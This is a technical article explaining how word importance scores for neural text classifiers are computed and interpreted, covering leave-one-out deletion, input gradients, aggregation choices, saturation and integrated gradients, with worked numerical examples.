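# Word importance scores for text classifiers: deletion, input gradients, and the difficulty of turning scores into reasons

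## What a word importance score measures

A word importance score is a number that represents how much one word of a text contributed to the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. Text classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative, pick out hospital notes that point to sepsis and assign standard codes to accident reports. Most recent ones are neural networks, and nobody can tell why such a network made a decision by reading its weights. Researchers therefore compute importance scores, one real number per word for a given text and output. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, treats "importance", "saliency" and "attribution" as the same thing. People usually view the scores as a saliency map, or heatmap, in which each word of the text is shaded according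 to its score.

### From a sentence to a predicted class

Suppose a classifier has to label the four-word review "not a bad film" as positive or negative. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word can count as one token. The software then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the token in all later calculations. A single entry in this vector has no meaning that a person could name. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) point out in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* that a method that works on embeddings first produces a separate score for every entry, and that the analyst therefore has to merge these into one score per word.

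The network's layers mix the embeddings of the whole text non-linearly, so the effect of "bad" on the result can depend on whether "not" comes before it. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, if the logit is 1.2 for positive and −1.0 for negative, the probability of "positive" is exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(−1.0)), or about 0.90. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

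Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, describe a current system of this kind, which assigns codes to written accounts of workplace injuries in the United States. A ready-made language model turns each account into a vector of 768 numbers. A small network with 256 hidden units then computes 49 logits, one for each type of event, and softmax converts these to probabilities. To see which words mattered, the engineers remove each word in turn and record the change in confidence.

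The probability of a class can change while its logit stays the same. If the negative logit in the example fell from −1.0 to −2.0 and the positive logit stayed at 1.2, the probability of "positive" would rise from 0.90 to 0.96. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximised the raw class score because a search that maximises the probability can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes. An importance score can also refer to either the logit or the probability, and one needs to know which to interpret it fully.

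### The question behind a score

Every word importance score describes how a classifier's output for a particular class and text would change if a word were different. There are two common ways to change the word. One is to delete it and run the classifier again, as Smetana and colleagues do. The other is to shift its embedding by a very small amount. The gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the output with respect to the embedding, gives the rate of change for such a shift.

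Words can also be scored for different classes. Smetana and colleagues use the class that the model predicted. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses the correct class, to find out what leads a model into error. The two classes are the same when the model classifies a text correctly, but when it misclassifies one, a word that supports the predicted class can count against the correct class.

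Some scores can be positive or negative. In Smetana and colleagues' work, a large positive score means that confidence collapsed without the word, so the word supported the prediction. A negative score means that the word pushed the output away from the predicted class. A score near zero means that removing the word on its own made little difference. Negative scores are informative about mistakes. In the film-review sentences that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky studied, "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" has the correct label "positive", and "skip" received −0.83 because the network did better without it. "Bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" received −0.82. Both words usually appear in bad reviews, but these sentences are favorable.

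Other scores are unsigned. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient for each pixel of an image, and early work on text did the same for each entry of an embedding. A high unsigned score shows that the output is sensitive to the word, but not whether the word raises or lowers it, so "skip" could score high in that review with no indication that it counted against the right answer. Sushil and colleagues compared both kinds of score on a hospital note that their network had correctly classified as non-septic. The unsigned score, the sum of the squared derivatives, gave only small positive values. The signed score had peaks above zero on "negative" and "infection", which came from a remark that a test was negative for infection, and below zero on "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia", which are signs that count towards sepsis.

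A word's importance score, whether positive or negative, applies to one prediction and does not describe the word in general. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) discusses a review that calls an actor "talented and terribly charismatic", where "terribly" strengthens the praise; before "boring" it would strengthen a complaint. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) measures a similar dependence on context in chemistry, with a classifier that uses counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Across the 4,512 test compounds, more of the epoxide substructure generally raised the predicted risk. An average over all compounds would have hidden that this effect vanished among steroids, where almost all the gradients for epoxide were just below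 zero. This agrees with laboratory findings from 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect.

Scores also depend on the model. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky averaged each word's score over all the test sentences that contain it, and "disaster" averaged 3.7 in one network and 0.02 in a simpler one trained on the same data. General statements about a word require a study of many predictions, and they tend to be ranges. *ExSum* (2022), which presents a method for building such statements, began with the rule that names of persons have positive scores in a sentiment classifier. The data supported a weaker rule, that names have small scores of either sign, with 91.6% of cases between −0.06 and 0.1.

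### Faithful and plausible explanations

A saliency map may look sensible and still misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would be relying on grounds that the model never used.

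Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the predictions with better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

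Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) report a similar case with a real network in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They computed unsigned gradient scores for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest of their three networks, the high scores all fell on the second clause, so a reader would conclude that the network had ignored "I hate the movie". But the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the result despite its low scores. Li and colleagues attributed the failure to the gradient, which is only a rough approximation when the model is highly non-linear.

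An odd-looking score may also be faithful. Wallace and colleagues wrote 66 positive reviews in which "terribly" came before a word such as "wonderful", and ranked the words in each review from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 by deletion and 1.1 by gradient, so it was nearly always the most negative word or close to it. They count this as a defect because the scores disregard what the word means in context. The scores are implausible, but whether they are also unfaithful depends on the network. If it has learned to treat "terribly" as negative wherever it occurs, the scores accurately reflect a flaw in the model.

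Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to be unfaithful on some inputs, because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes and so loses information. They would rather have researchers establish how faithful a method is, and for which models and kinds of text. They say heatmaps rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. Independence may not hold even in a phrase as short as "not a bad film", where "not" changes the effect of "bad".

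### Where the methods come from

Both methods are older than their use on text. In two 2008 papers, Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single predictions by leaving out features and measuring how far the output moved. Baehrens and colleagues, who credit that work, used the gradient of the predicted probability instead. Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and found that one backward pass was enough to produce a map of the whole image. Li, Chen and colleagues then applied gradients to words. A year later two of them, Li and Jurafsky, joined Monroe to write the erasure paper, which introduced the deletion of single words as a way to interpret neural text classifiers. They criticised the earlier gradient paper for assuming too strongly that the class score is a linear combination of the inputs. Both papers used small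 recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. These networks are now of historical interest, since the best of them put 52.6% of sentences into the right one of five sentiment classes. Deletion was still in use in August 2026, in AISA.

### A list of numbers where the reader wants a reason

For a text of n words, each of these methods returns a list of n real numbers. Someone who asks why a classifier gave a certain answer usually wants a discrete explanation of which words mattered, how they worked together, and what rule was applied. The example from the beginning shows the difference. The scores below are invented. Each is the drop in the probability of "positive", from 0.90, when only that word is removed.

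| Word | not | a | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score (invented) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

A satisfying answer would be that the review is positive because "not" reverses "bad". This answer selects two of the four words and states how they are related. Even selecting the pair requires someone to choose a cut-off score. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps "not" and "bad", while 0.6 keeps only "not", and nothing in the list justifies choosing one over the other.

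The relation is harder to recover. The four scores add up to 1.37. If each word contributed its own score to the probability, removing all four would give a probability of 0.90 − 1.37, or −0.47, which is impossible. So some of the words must interact, meaning that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The scores don't determine what kind of interaction this is. The network may have learned that "not" turns a following adjective into its opposite, or it may have learned "not a bad" as a stock phrase of praise. Both fit the four scores, but they could lead to different predictions for "not a dull film", which doesn't contain the stock phrase.

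In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) observe that the shaded words in a heatmap suggest the model predicts from a weighted sum of words, as a linear model does. They note that this can mislead when the network combines words in any other way.

A classification rule can look very different from a list of weights. *A Sea of Words* (2022), which studies a method that explains text classifiers by short sets of words, considers a model that calls a review positive exactly when both "very" and "good" are present. Sushil and colleagues built a set of artificial hospital documents with a more complex rule. A document is labelled septic if it mentions, without negation, an infection and at least two signs of inflammation. "At least two" is a condition on a group of words, so no single word's score can express it. Sushil and colleagues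 object that importance scores don't show how the important parts of a text combine. To get rules, they first had to discard most of the numerical detail by sorting the scores into five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with the middle level reserved for phrases absent from the document. A separate rule-learning program then searched for combinations of levels that reproduced the network's predictions.

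## Scoring a word by deleting it

The deletion method usually goes by the name leave-one-out, although some papers call it erasure or occlusion. It needs only the classifier's output, so it works on any classifier that returns probabilities or logits, even if the analyst can't see the network's weights. For a text of n words, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a class y, usually the one that the classifier predicts for the full text.
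2. Run the classifier on the full text x and record the output for y.
3. Run the classifier n more times, each time with a different word missing, and record the output for y again.
4. Subtract each of these n outputs from the output for the full text.

Feng and colleagues write the score of the i-th word as

g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

where f is the probability of class y. They subtract in this order so that a word gets a positive score when confidence falls without it. Five runs of this kind would produce the invented scores for "not a bad film":

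| Text | Probability of "positive" | Score of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| not a bad film | 0.90 | |
| a bad film | 0.08 | not: 0.82 |
| not bad film | 0.88 | a: 0.02 |
| not a film | 0.40 | bad: 0.50 |
| not a bad | 0.87 | film: 0.03 |

Without "not", the classifier would predict "negative", but the score still measures the change in its confidence in "positive". Scoring every word in a 300-word text takes 301 runs, one on the full text and one for each deletion. Feng and colleagues consider this too inefficient for long texts, so they approximate the scores with the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

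### Probability or logit

The output f can be a probability or a logit, and the two can give very different scores. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the logit for "negative" stays at 0. The probability of "positive" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit for "positive". If z is 4 for one text and deleting a word lowers it by 2, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881. If z is 1 for another text and deleting the same word also lowers it by 2, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.269. The word scores 2 in both texts when f is the logit, but 0.10 in the first and 0.46 in the second when f is the probability.

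The difference arises because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1. When a classifier is almost certain, deleting a word can remove much of the evidence and barely change the probability. Probability scores show how much a word changed the classifier's confidence in one text, but they are unreliable for comparing the word's importance across texts.

A third option is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With two classes and natural logarithms, this equals the difference between the two logits, so it also depends on the other class's logit. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) computes deletion scores this way, but with base-2 logarithms. A fall of 2 in the logit then gives a score of about 2.9, whatever the logit's starting value.

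Wallace and colleagues treat the change in confidence as equivalent to the change in the class score or in the cross-entropy loss, −log p. Confidence and loss give the same ranking of words within a single text, because the loss rises whenever the probability p falls, but the sizes of the scores differ. The raw class score can give a different ranking if a deletion also changes the logits of other classes.

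In their erasure paper, Li and colleagues score a word by the relative change in the loss on the correct label when the word is deleted. This is the loss without the word divided by the loss with it, minus 1. (The printed formula has the opposite sign from the paper's tables.) The score can't fall below −1, since a loss can't be negative, but it has no upper limit. The −0.83 for "skip" means the loss fell by 83% without the word. "Masterpiece" averaged 104 in the most accurate of the three networks and 3.3 in the least accurate.

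These large values are hard to interpret. In a single sentence, a score of 104 could mean that the probability of the correct label fell from 0.99 to 0.35, or only from 0.999 to 0.90. Li and colleagues take the better networks' higher scores as a sign of greater sensitivity to sentiment words, presumably because these networks have gates that control the flow of information. But a more certain network also has a smaller loss in the denominator, which could account for part of the difference in scores.

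The negative scores were more directly useful because they showed some kinds of sentence that the best network handled badly. The lowest score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review with one point of praise. Other low scores were for sentiment words that described the plot, had the opposite of their usual meaning, or appeared in ironic or hypothetical remarks such as "i should be enjoying this".

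Leave-one-out can also compare whole probability distributions. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies it to the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The method deletes one earlier word and measures the shift in the model's next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has no sign. A large shift may involve only tokens that the model never wrote, so the method adds a condition on the most probable token to tie the shift to the word that the model produced.

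### What to put in the word's place

There are several ways to "delete" a word, and the usual ones all give the classifier an input unlike its training texts.

| Method | What the classifier receives | How this differs from training text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | A shorter text in which later words move up one place | Often ungrammatical, as in "not bad film" |
| Zero vector | An embedding made up of zeros | No real word has this embedding |
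| Unknown-word token | The stand-in for words outside the vocabulary | Rare in ordinary text |
| Mask token | The placeholder that some language models learn to fill in | Absent from the labelled texts |
| Attention mask | The full text, with the network's access to one word blocked | Leaves a gap in the sequence of positions |
| Language-model sample | Another word that is likely in the same place | Grammatical, but may make no sense for the task |

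Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The usual objection to using them is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words is clearly what caused the output to change.

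Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things like the network's random initial weights. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. If an analyst scores each word by replacing it with a mask token, every score includes the classifier's output for a lone mask token. That output is largely arbitrary because the training data contained no such example.

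To compare methods of removal, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers from ten random starting points on each of two datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of sentence pairs. The classifiers used BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in masked words. The researchers removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. The same tokens were missing for every method, so the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to the method.

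The mask token and the attention mask lowered accuracy the least. Plain deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT. With words sampled from a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method, even though sampling produces the most natural text. But accuracy is only a proxy for how strange an input is, and a sampled word can also lower it by carrying evidence for the wrong class.

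Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which trains the classifier on incomplete texts as well. It adds a second copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts and almost eliminated the differences between methods of removing tokens. It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

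The drawback is that the scores then describe the retrained classifier, while someone auditing a classifier already in use needs scores for that one. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes this point about a related method that also adapts the model to altered inputs.

### Replacements from a language model

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) tries to avoid strange inputs without retraining. The method replaces a word with a mask token and uses BERT to estimate the probability of every candidate to fill it. It runs the classifier with each candidate above a minimum probability and averages the outputs, weighting each by the candidate's probability. This average replaces the output for the shortened text.

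Averaging the classifier's output over BERT's candidate words works poorly for predictable words, because the original word is itself one of the candidates. If BERT gives it a probability of q, the original output has a weight of q in the average. The other candidates share the remaining 1 − q, so the averaged class probability can differ from the original by at most 1 − q. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793, which limits its score to about 0.02 however much the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones three times, and the word's score stayed near zero each time.

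*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) identifies another weakness. A language model can always produce a grammatical sentence that makes no sense for the task, and it cannot detect this. A word also doesn't always have a one-word substitute, because replacing it may require restructuring the rest of the sentence.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization improves on plain deletion. The original study had evaluated the scores with a test that, like marginalization itself, used BERT to replace words. Marginalization ranked first when they repeated that test, but it ranked last, and plain deletion first, when they deleted the words instead. Four further tests that avoided this bias showed no advantage for marginalization.

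Part of the reason is that deleting one word is a small change. Pham and colleagues report that it lowers a classifier's accuracy only marginally, whereas Hase and colleagues removed at least a fifth of each text. Natural replacements did help with LIME, a method that removes about half the words at a time and fits a linear model to the results, but only on tests that retrained the classifier. The out-of-distribution objection is therefore weaker for leave-one-out than for methods that remove many words. But a small average effect doesn't rule out an odd result in a particular text, so it makes sense to check an important score with a second method of removal.

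The same caution applies to more recent models. Basu and Chakraborty tested importance scores on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They measured how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For scores from the attention weights of Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the figure was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher figure, 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. They left out the mask token because it produces degenerate outputs in models that generate text one token at a time, so the 2021 advice to use it doesn't carry over to these models.

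### Redundant words

Even with a perfect method of removal, deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or "delightful" and negative otherwise, and a review contains both. Without "superb", the review still contains "delightful", so the output stays the same and "superb" scores zero. "Delightful" scores zero for the same reason. Neither word would appear to matter in the heatmap, yet deleting both would reverse the prediction.

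The probability scale can produce a milder version of this effect. Suppose each word adds 4 to the logit, which is 8 with both words and 0 with neither. Deleting either word lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.982, a score of about 0.02, while deleting both lowers it to 0.5. Measuring the change in the logit instead solves the problem here, because each word then scores 4. It doesn't help with the first classifier, whose logit also stays the same after a single deletion.

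Wallace and colleagues used a variant of leave-one-out that replaces confidence with a measure of how many similar training examples have the predicted class. When a review expresses praise in several ways, deleting one sentiment word barely changes this measure, and sometimes no word received a significant score. Scores based on confidence picked out more of the sentiment words, but also more irrelevant words.

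A score near zero can also reveal a fault in the model. Feng and colleagues describe a question-answering model that reads a passage about where two football teams practised. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" With "Broncos" deleted, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer, and its confidence in where the answer began rose from 0.90 to 0.92. Feng and colleagues see this as a fault in the model, since the low score correctly shows that the model doesn't need the word. The score alone doesn't show whether the model ignored "Broncos" or found the same information elsewhere.

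A high score doesn't mean the information is necessary for the task either. Li and colleagues also erased single entries of word embeddings by setting them to zero in networks that predicted properties such as a word's part of speech. In one widely used set of embeddings, entry 31 had by far the highest score on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, entry 26 became dominant. Removing both and retraining did not reduce performance.

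### Deleting sets of words

The direct way to find redundant words is to delete them together. Testing every pair in a 20-word sentence takes only 190 runs, but it misses cases where three words can each stand in for the others. A complete search has to test every subset of the words. Each word can be present or absent, so a text of n words has 2^n versions, which is 1,024 for ten words and more than a million for twenty. The hotel reviews that Li and colleagues studied average 120 words, which gives about 10^36 versions. Hase and colleagues usually allowed 1,000 passes through the network per explanation, so they could search exhaustively only in texts of about ten tokens or fewer.

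Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Since they could not try every set, they trained a second network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to a reward. This network keeps or removes each word in the text. If the label changes, the reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed; otherwise it is 0. A penalty for switching between "keep" and "remove" within a sentence favors removing whole phrases.

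Li and colleagues applied this to two classifiers that rate hotels from 1 to 5 on value, rooms, service and location. In their sample reviews, the removed words were often phrases about the relevant aspect of the hotel. The second network had to remove more words for one of the classifiers, and it sometimes took out passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues conclude that the other classifier is better, but the evidence is limited. The search is approximate, so a smaller set of words may exist, and a failed search would produce the same result as a poor classifier. The classifier that needed more deletions was also weak, with an accuracy of 29.8% on rooms and 30.5% on value.

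### Accident reports in 2026

Smetana and colleagues apply the simplest form of leave-one-out to their accident reports, computing a new embedding for the whole report after each deletion. They score the words separately for the type of event, the source of the injury, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. They describe the scores as "purely for exploratory purposes".

Smetana and colleagues give one worked example, a report of a machine that struck a natural gas line and caused an explosion. The important words for the source of the injury included "natural gas line" and "explosion". Those for the nature of the injury included "third-degree" and "burns", and those for the part of the body included "face", "arm" and "hand". They conclude that the predictions reflect "genuine reading of the narrative rather than a shared lexical shortcut".

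One example is not enough to support this claim. The four networks highlighted different words, which is evidence against a single shortcut common to all of them, but each could still have its own. A network that assigned the code for burns whenever it found the word "burns" would produce the same highlights. The example also comes from a database of fatal accidents that the networks were not trained on. In a sample of 100 reports from that database, the event network agreed with a human coder only 54% of the time.

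Scoring words by the change in probability is a further difficulty for these reports, because when a network is nearly certain, a deletion can lower the logit considerably and still leave the word with a score close to zero. Smetana and colleagues measure how strongly each network concentrates its probability on a few codes, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. The event network averaged 0.976 on the fatal accidents.

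## Scoring words by the input gradient

Leave-one-out runs the classifier again for every word. The input gradient estimates the same scores from a single run. After computing the output, the software works backwards through the network's layers to find the derivative of the output with respect to every entry of every embedding. Standard software already includes this step because training a neural network uses the same kind of backward pass. But the analyst needs access to the network's weights, which companies rarely give when they offer a model only through an online interface.

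### An estimate of deletion

Let f be the classifier's output for the chosen class, either a probability or a logit, and let v_i be the embedding of word i. Suppose the analyst multiplies v_i by a factor t and leaves the other embeddings unchanged. At t = 1 the classifier receives the real text, and at t = 0 the embedding of word i consists of zeros. If φ(t) is the output for each value of t, the chain rule gives its slope at t = 1:

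φ′(1) = (gradient of f with respect to v_i) · v_i

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The sum is the word's gradient-times-input score.

A straight line from t = 1 back to t = 0, with the slope at t = 1, gives an estimate of the output without the word, φ(0) ≈ φ(1) − φ′(1). The score, φ′(1), therefore estimates φ(1) − φ(0), the fall in the output when the embedding goes to zero. A positive score means the word supports the class, as in leave-one-out.

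Wallace and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They represent each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, and they describe it as a way to simulate removing the word.

The estimate is exact if the output is a straight-line function of the embedding. Otherwise the true fall is

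φ(1) − φ(0) = φ′(1) − ½ φ″(τ)

for some τ between 0 and 1, where φ″ is the second derivative, or curvature. The change from logits to probabilities is enough to cause an error. Take again a word that adds 2 to the logit of a two-class classifier, and let the logit rise in a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1. If the full text has a logit of 4, removing the word lowers the probability by 0.10. The slope of the probability curve at that point is 0.982 × 0.018, so gradient-times-input gives about 0.035, roughly a third of the true fall. If the full text has a logit of 1, the estimate is 0.39 and the true fall is 0.46. When f is the logit, there is no error in either case.

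Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, work out the error for any set of words. It is half of ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the embeddings and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, at some point between the masked and the full text. The error can therefore grow with the square of the size of the change, and removing a word is a large change. They also state a minimum error for cases where no eigenvalue of H is close to zero, but this minimum doesn't hold in general, because upward and downward curvature can cancel. If H has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Δ is (1, 1), their formula gives a minimum of 1, but the actual error is 0.

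Even a perfect estimate of φ(1) − φ(0) would differ from the effect of deleting the word, because a word with a zero embedding still takes up a position in the text. Setting the embedding of "not" to zero in "not a bad film" leaves a zero vector in position one and "a bad film" in positions two to four. Deleting "not" moves those three words to positions one to three. Networks that encode word order can respond differently to the two inputs. Gradient-times-input therefore approximates the zero-vector form of deletion, and it shares the weakness of relying on an embedding of zeros, which no real word has.

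Many questions are about replacing a word rather than removing it, and the gradient can estimate this too. If the new word has the embedding u, the output changes by about the gradient times (u − v_i). This estimate can be very different from the score for removal. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial on Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, examines a negative review of an actress's performance to see whether a sentiment classifier is sexist. Two gradient methods gave considerable weight to "actress" and "her". But when the analyst changed these words to "actor" and "his", the classifier made the same prediction with almost the same confidence. The scores compared each word with an absence of information, so they did not measure the effect of swapping one word for another.

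### What a gradient costs

The longer the text, the more model runs the input gradient avoids compared with leave-one-out. The number of runs rises with the number of features for deletion methods but not for gradient methods, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, a library of explanation methods.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gradient-times-input took an average of 0.63 seconds per review. Value Zeroing, which blanks out the network's internal representation of one token at a time, took 45.20 seconds, about 70 times as long. They used an existing software library, so the timings also depend on how it implements each method.

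The input gradient's advantage is smaller when an analyst wants scores for many classes. A backward pass starts from one output, so scoring the words of an accident report for all 49 event codes in Smetana and colleagues' classifier would take 49 backward passes, while a single round of deletions produces the changes for all 49 codes.

### From a vector to a single number

An analyst can reduce a word's input gradient to one score in several ways, and the choice can determine whether the word appears important. The table applies four common methods to a word with a gradient of (3, −3) and an embedding of (1, 1).

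| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Add the absolute values of the gradient's entries: 3 + 3 | 6 |
| L2 norm | Add the squares and take the square root: √(9 + 9) | 4.24 |
| Mean | Average the entries with their signs: (3 − 3) / 2 | 0 |
| Dot product | Multiply by the embedding and add: 3 × 1 + (−3) × 1 | 0 |

The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. Here the output is quite sensitive to such movements, but the steepest direction may have nothing to do with the word itself. The dot product measures change only along the line between the word's embedding and zero, where the effects of the two entries cancel. If the embedding were (1, −1), the dot product would be 6, while the norms and the mean would stay the same because they don't use the embedding.

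The mean of the gradient's entries is the hardest score to justify. It is proportional to the effect of raising every entry of the word's embedding by the same amount, and we have no reason to think this change corresponds to anything in the language. Gradient entries with opposite signs also cancel, so a word with a large gradient can score zero.

The two norms have no sign, so they are poor at showing a reversal in meaning. In the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, an analyst changes "tedious" to "exciting" in the sentence "a sometimes tedious film", and the classifier's prediction changes from negative to positive. Signed scores change substantially, while the L2 norms hardly change. We would expect this if both adjectives influence the classifier strongly but in opposite directions.

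The sign of a gradient-times-input score may be unreliable, though. The same tutorial shows a sentence for which the method gave the opposite result to the other methods, and advises against relying on it for that classifier. It generally recommends looking for patterns that several methods share, then testing them by editing the text.

Software doesn't always make it obvious which method it uses. ferret, a Python library for explaining text classifiers, computes the gradient of a logit and adds up the entries for each token. By default, it first multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the embedding, so the total is the dot product. If an analyst turns off this multiplication, the total is the L1 norm, because ferret calls a Captum function that returns absolute values by default. To get the sum of the gradient's entries with their signs, the analyst also has to turn off the absolute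 values. For the gradient and embedding in the table, the dot product is 0, the L1 norm is 6 and the signed sum is 0.

Unless the analyst specifies a class, ferret's gradient function explains the class with index 1, even if the classifier predicted a different one. If class 1 in a sentiment classifier is "positive", the scores for a review classified as negative would show support for "positive", and the words that led to the prediction would tend to have negative scores.

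### Combining pieces of words

Gradient methods score tokens, and many classifiers split less common words into several tokens. With the dot product, adding the tokens' scores gives a score for the word. This follows from the derivation above, because the sum is the slope at t = 1 when all the word's token embeddings are multiplied by the same factor t. If "charismatic" consists of two tokens with scores of 0.3 and −0.1, the word's score is 0.2, which estimates the effect of setting both embeddings to zero.

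Norms cannot be interpreted this way as a removal, so the rule for combining them is more a matter of convention. Treating the pieces as one long vector means adding their L1 norms, or taking the square root of the sum of their squared L2 norms. Both give a word a higher score if the tokenizer splits it into more pieces with similar gradients. Averaging avoids this, but can hide one important piece among several unimportant ones. Taking the largest score keeps that piece but ignores the rest. A word's rank can depend on the rule, so a published saliency map should include the rule used to make it.

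Some tools leave this step to the analyst. ferret's gradient code returns one score per token, including the markers that the tokenizer adds at the start and end of a text. The Learning Interpretability Tool also shows gradient scores for tokens, but it splits the text at spaces and punctuation for LIME, which removes whole words, so the gradient and LIME scores often can't be compared directly.

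### Saturation

A gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of the real text. If the output has already reached a ceiling, the gradient can be zero for words that took it there. Take a classifier with the output

f = min(1, a + b)

where a and b are the amounts of praise that two words express. At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, so small changes to either word leave the output at 1. Both gradients are 0, and so are both gradient-times-input scores. Leave-one-out also gives each word 0, because the other word is enough to keep the output at 1.

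Deletion and the gradient can also give different scores. Potts gives the example of a function with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient-times-input gives a score of 0. But setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so deletion gives a score of 1.

According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, there is no simple way to tell whether a token with a zero gradient is irrelevant or saturated. Running the model once more with the word's embedding set to zero would reveal the problem in Potts's example, but not in the two-word example, where the analyst would have to remove both words. Using the logit instead of the probability avoids the flattening caused by the softmax function, but it doesn't help with flat regions inside the network, which may occur when the hidden units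 have a floor or a ceiling.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs. The series starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for absent information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. For entry j of an embedding, the score is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_j dα

At α = 0 the classifier receives the baseline, at α = 1 the real text, and at α = 0.5 the point halfway between them. All the word embeddings change together as α changes. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries of its embedding. With a baseline of zeros, this is the gradient-times-input score, except that it uses the average gradient over α instead of the gradient at the real text.

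In the example with two words, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5, and each word scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

This property is called completeness, and it holds for every differentiable network. In symbols, the scores satisfy

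Σ_j IG_j = f(x) − f(x′)

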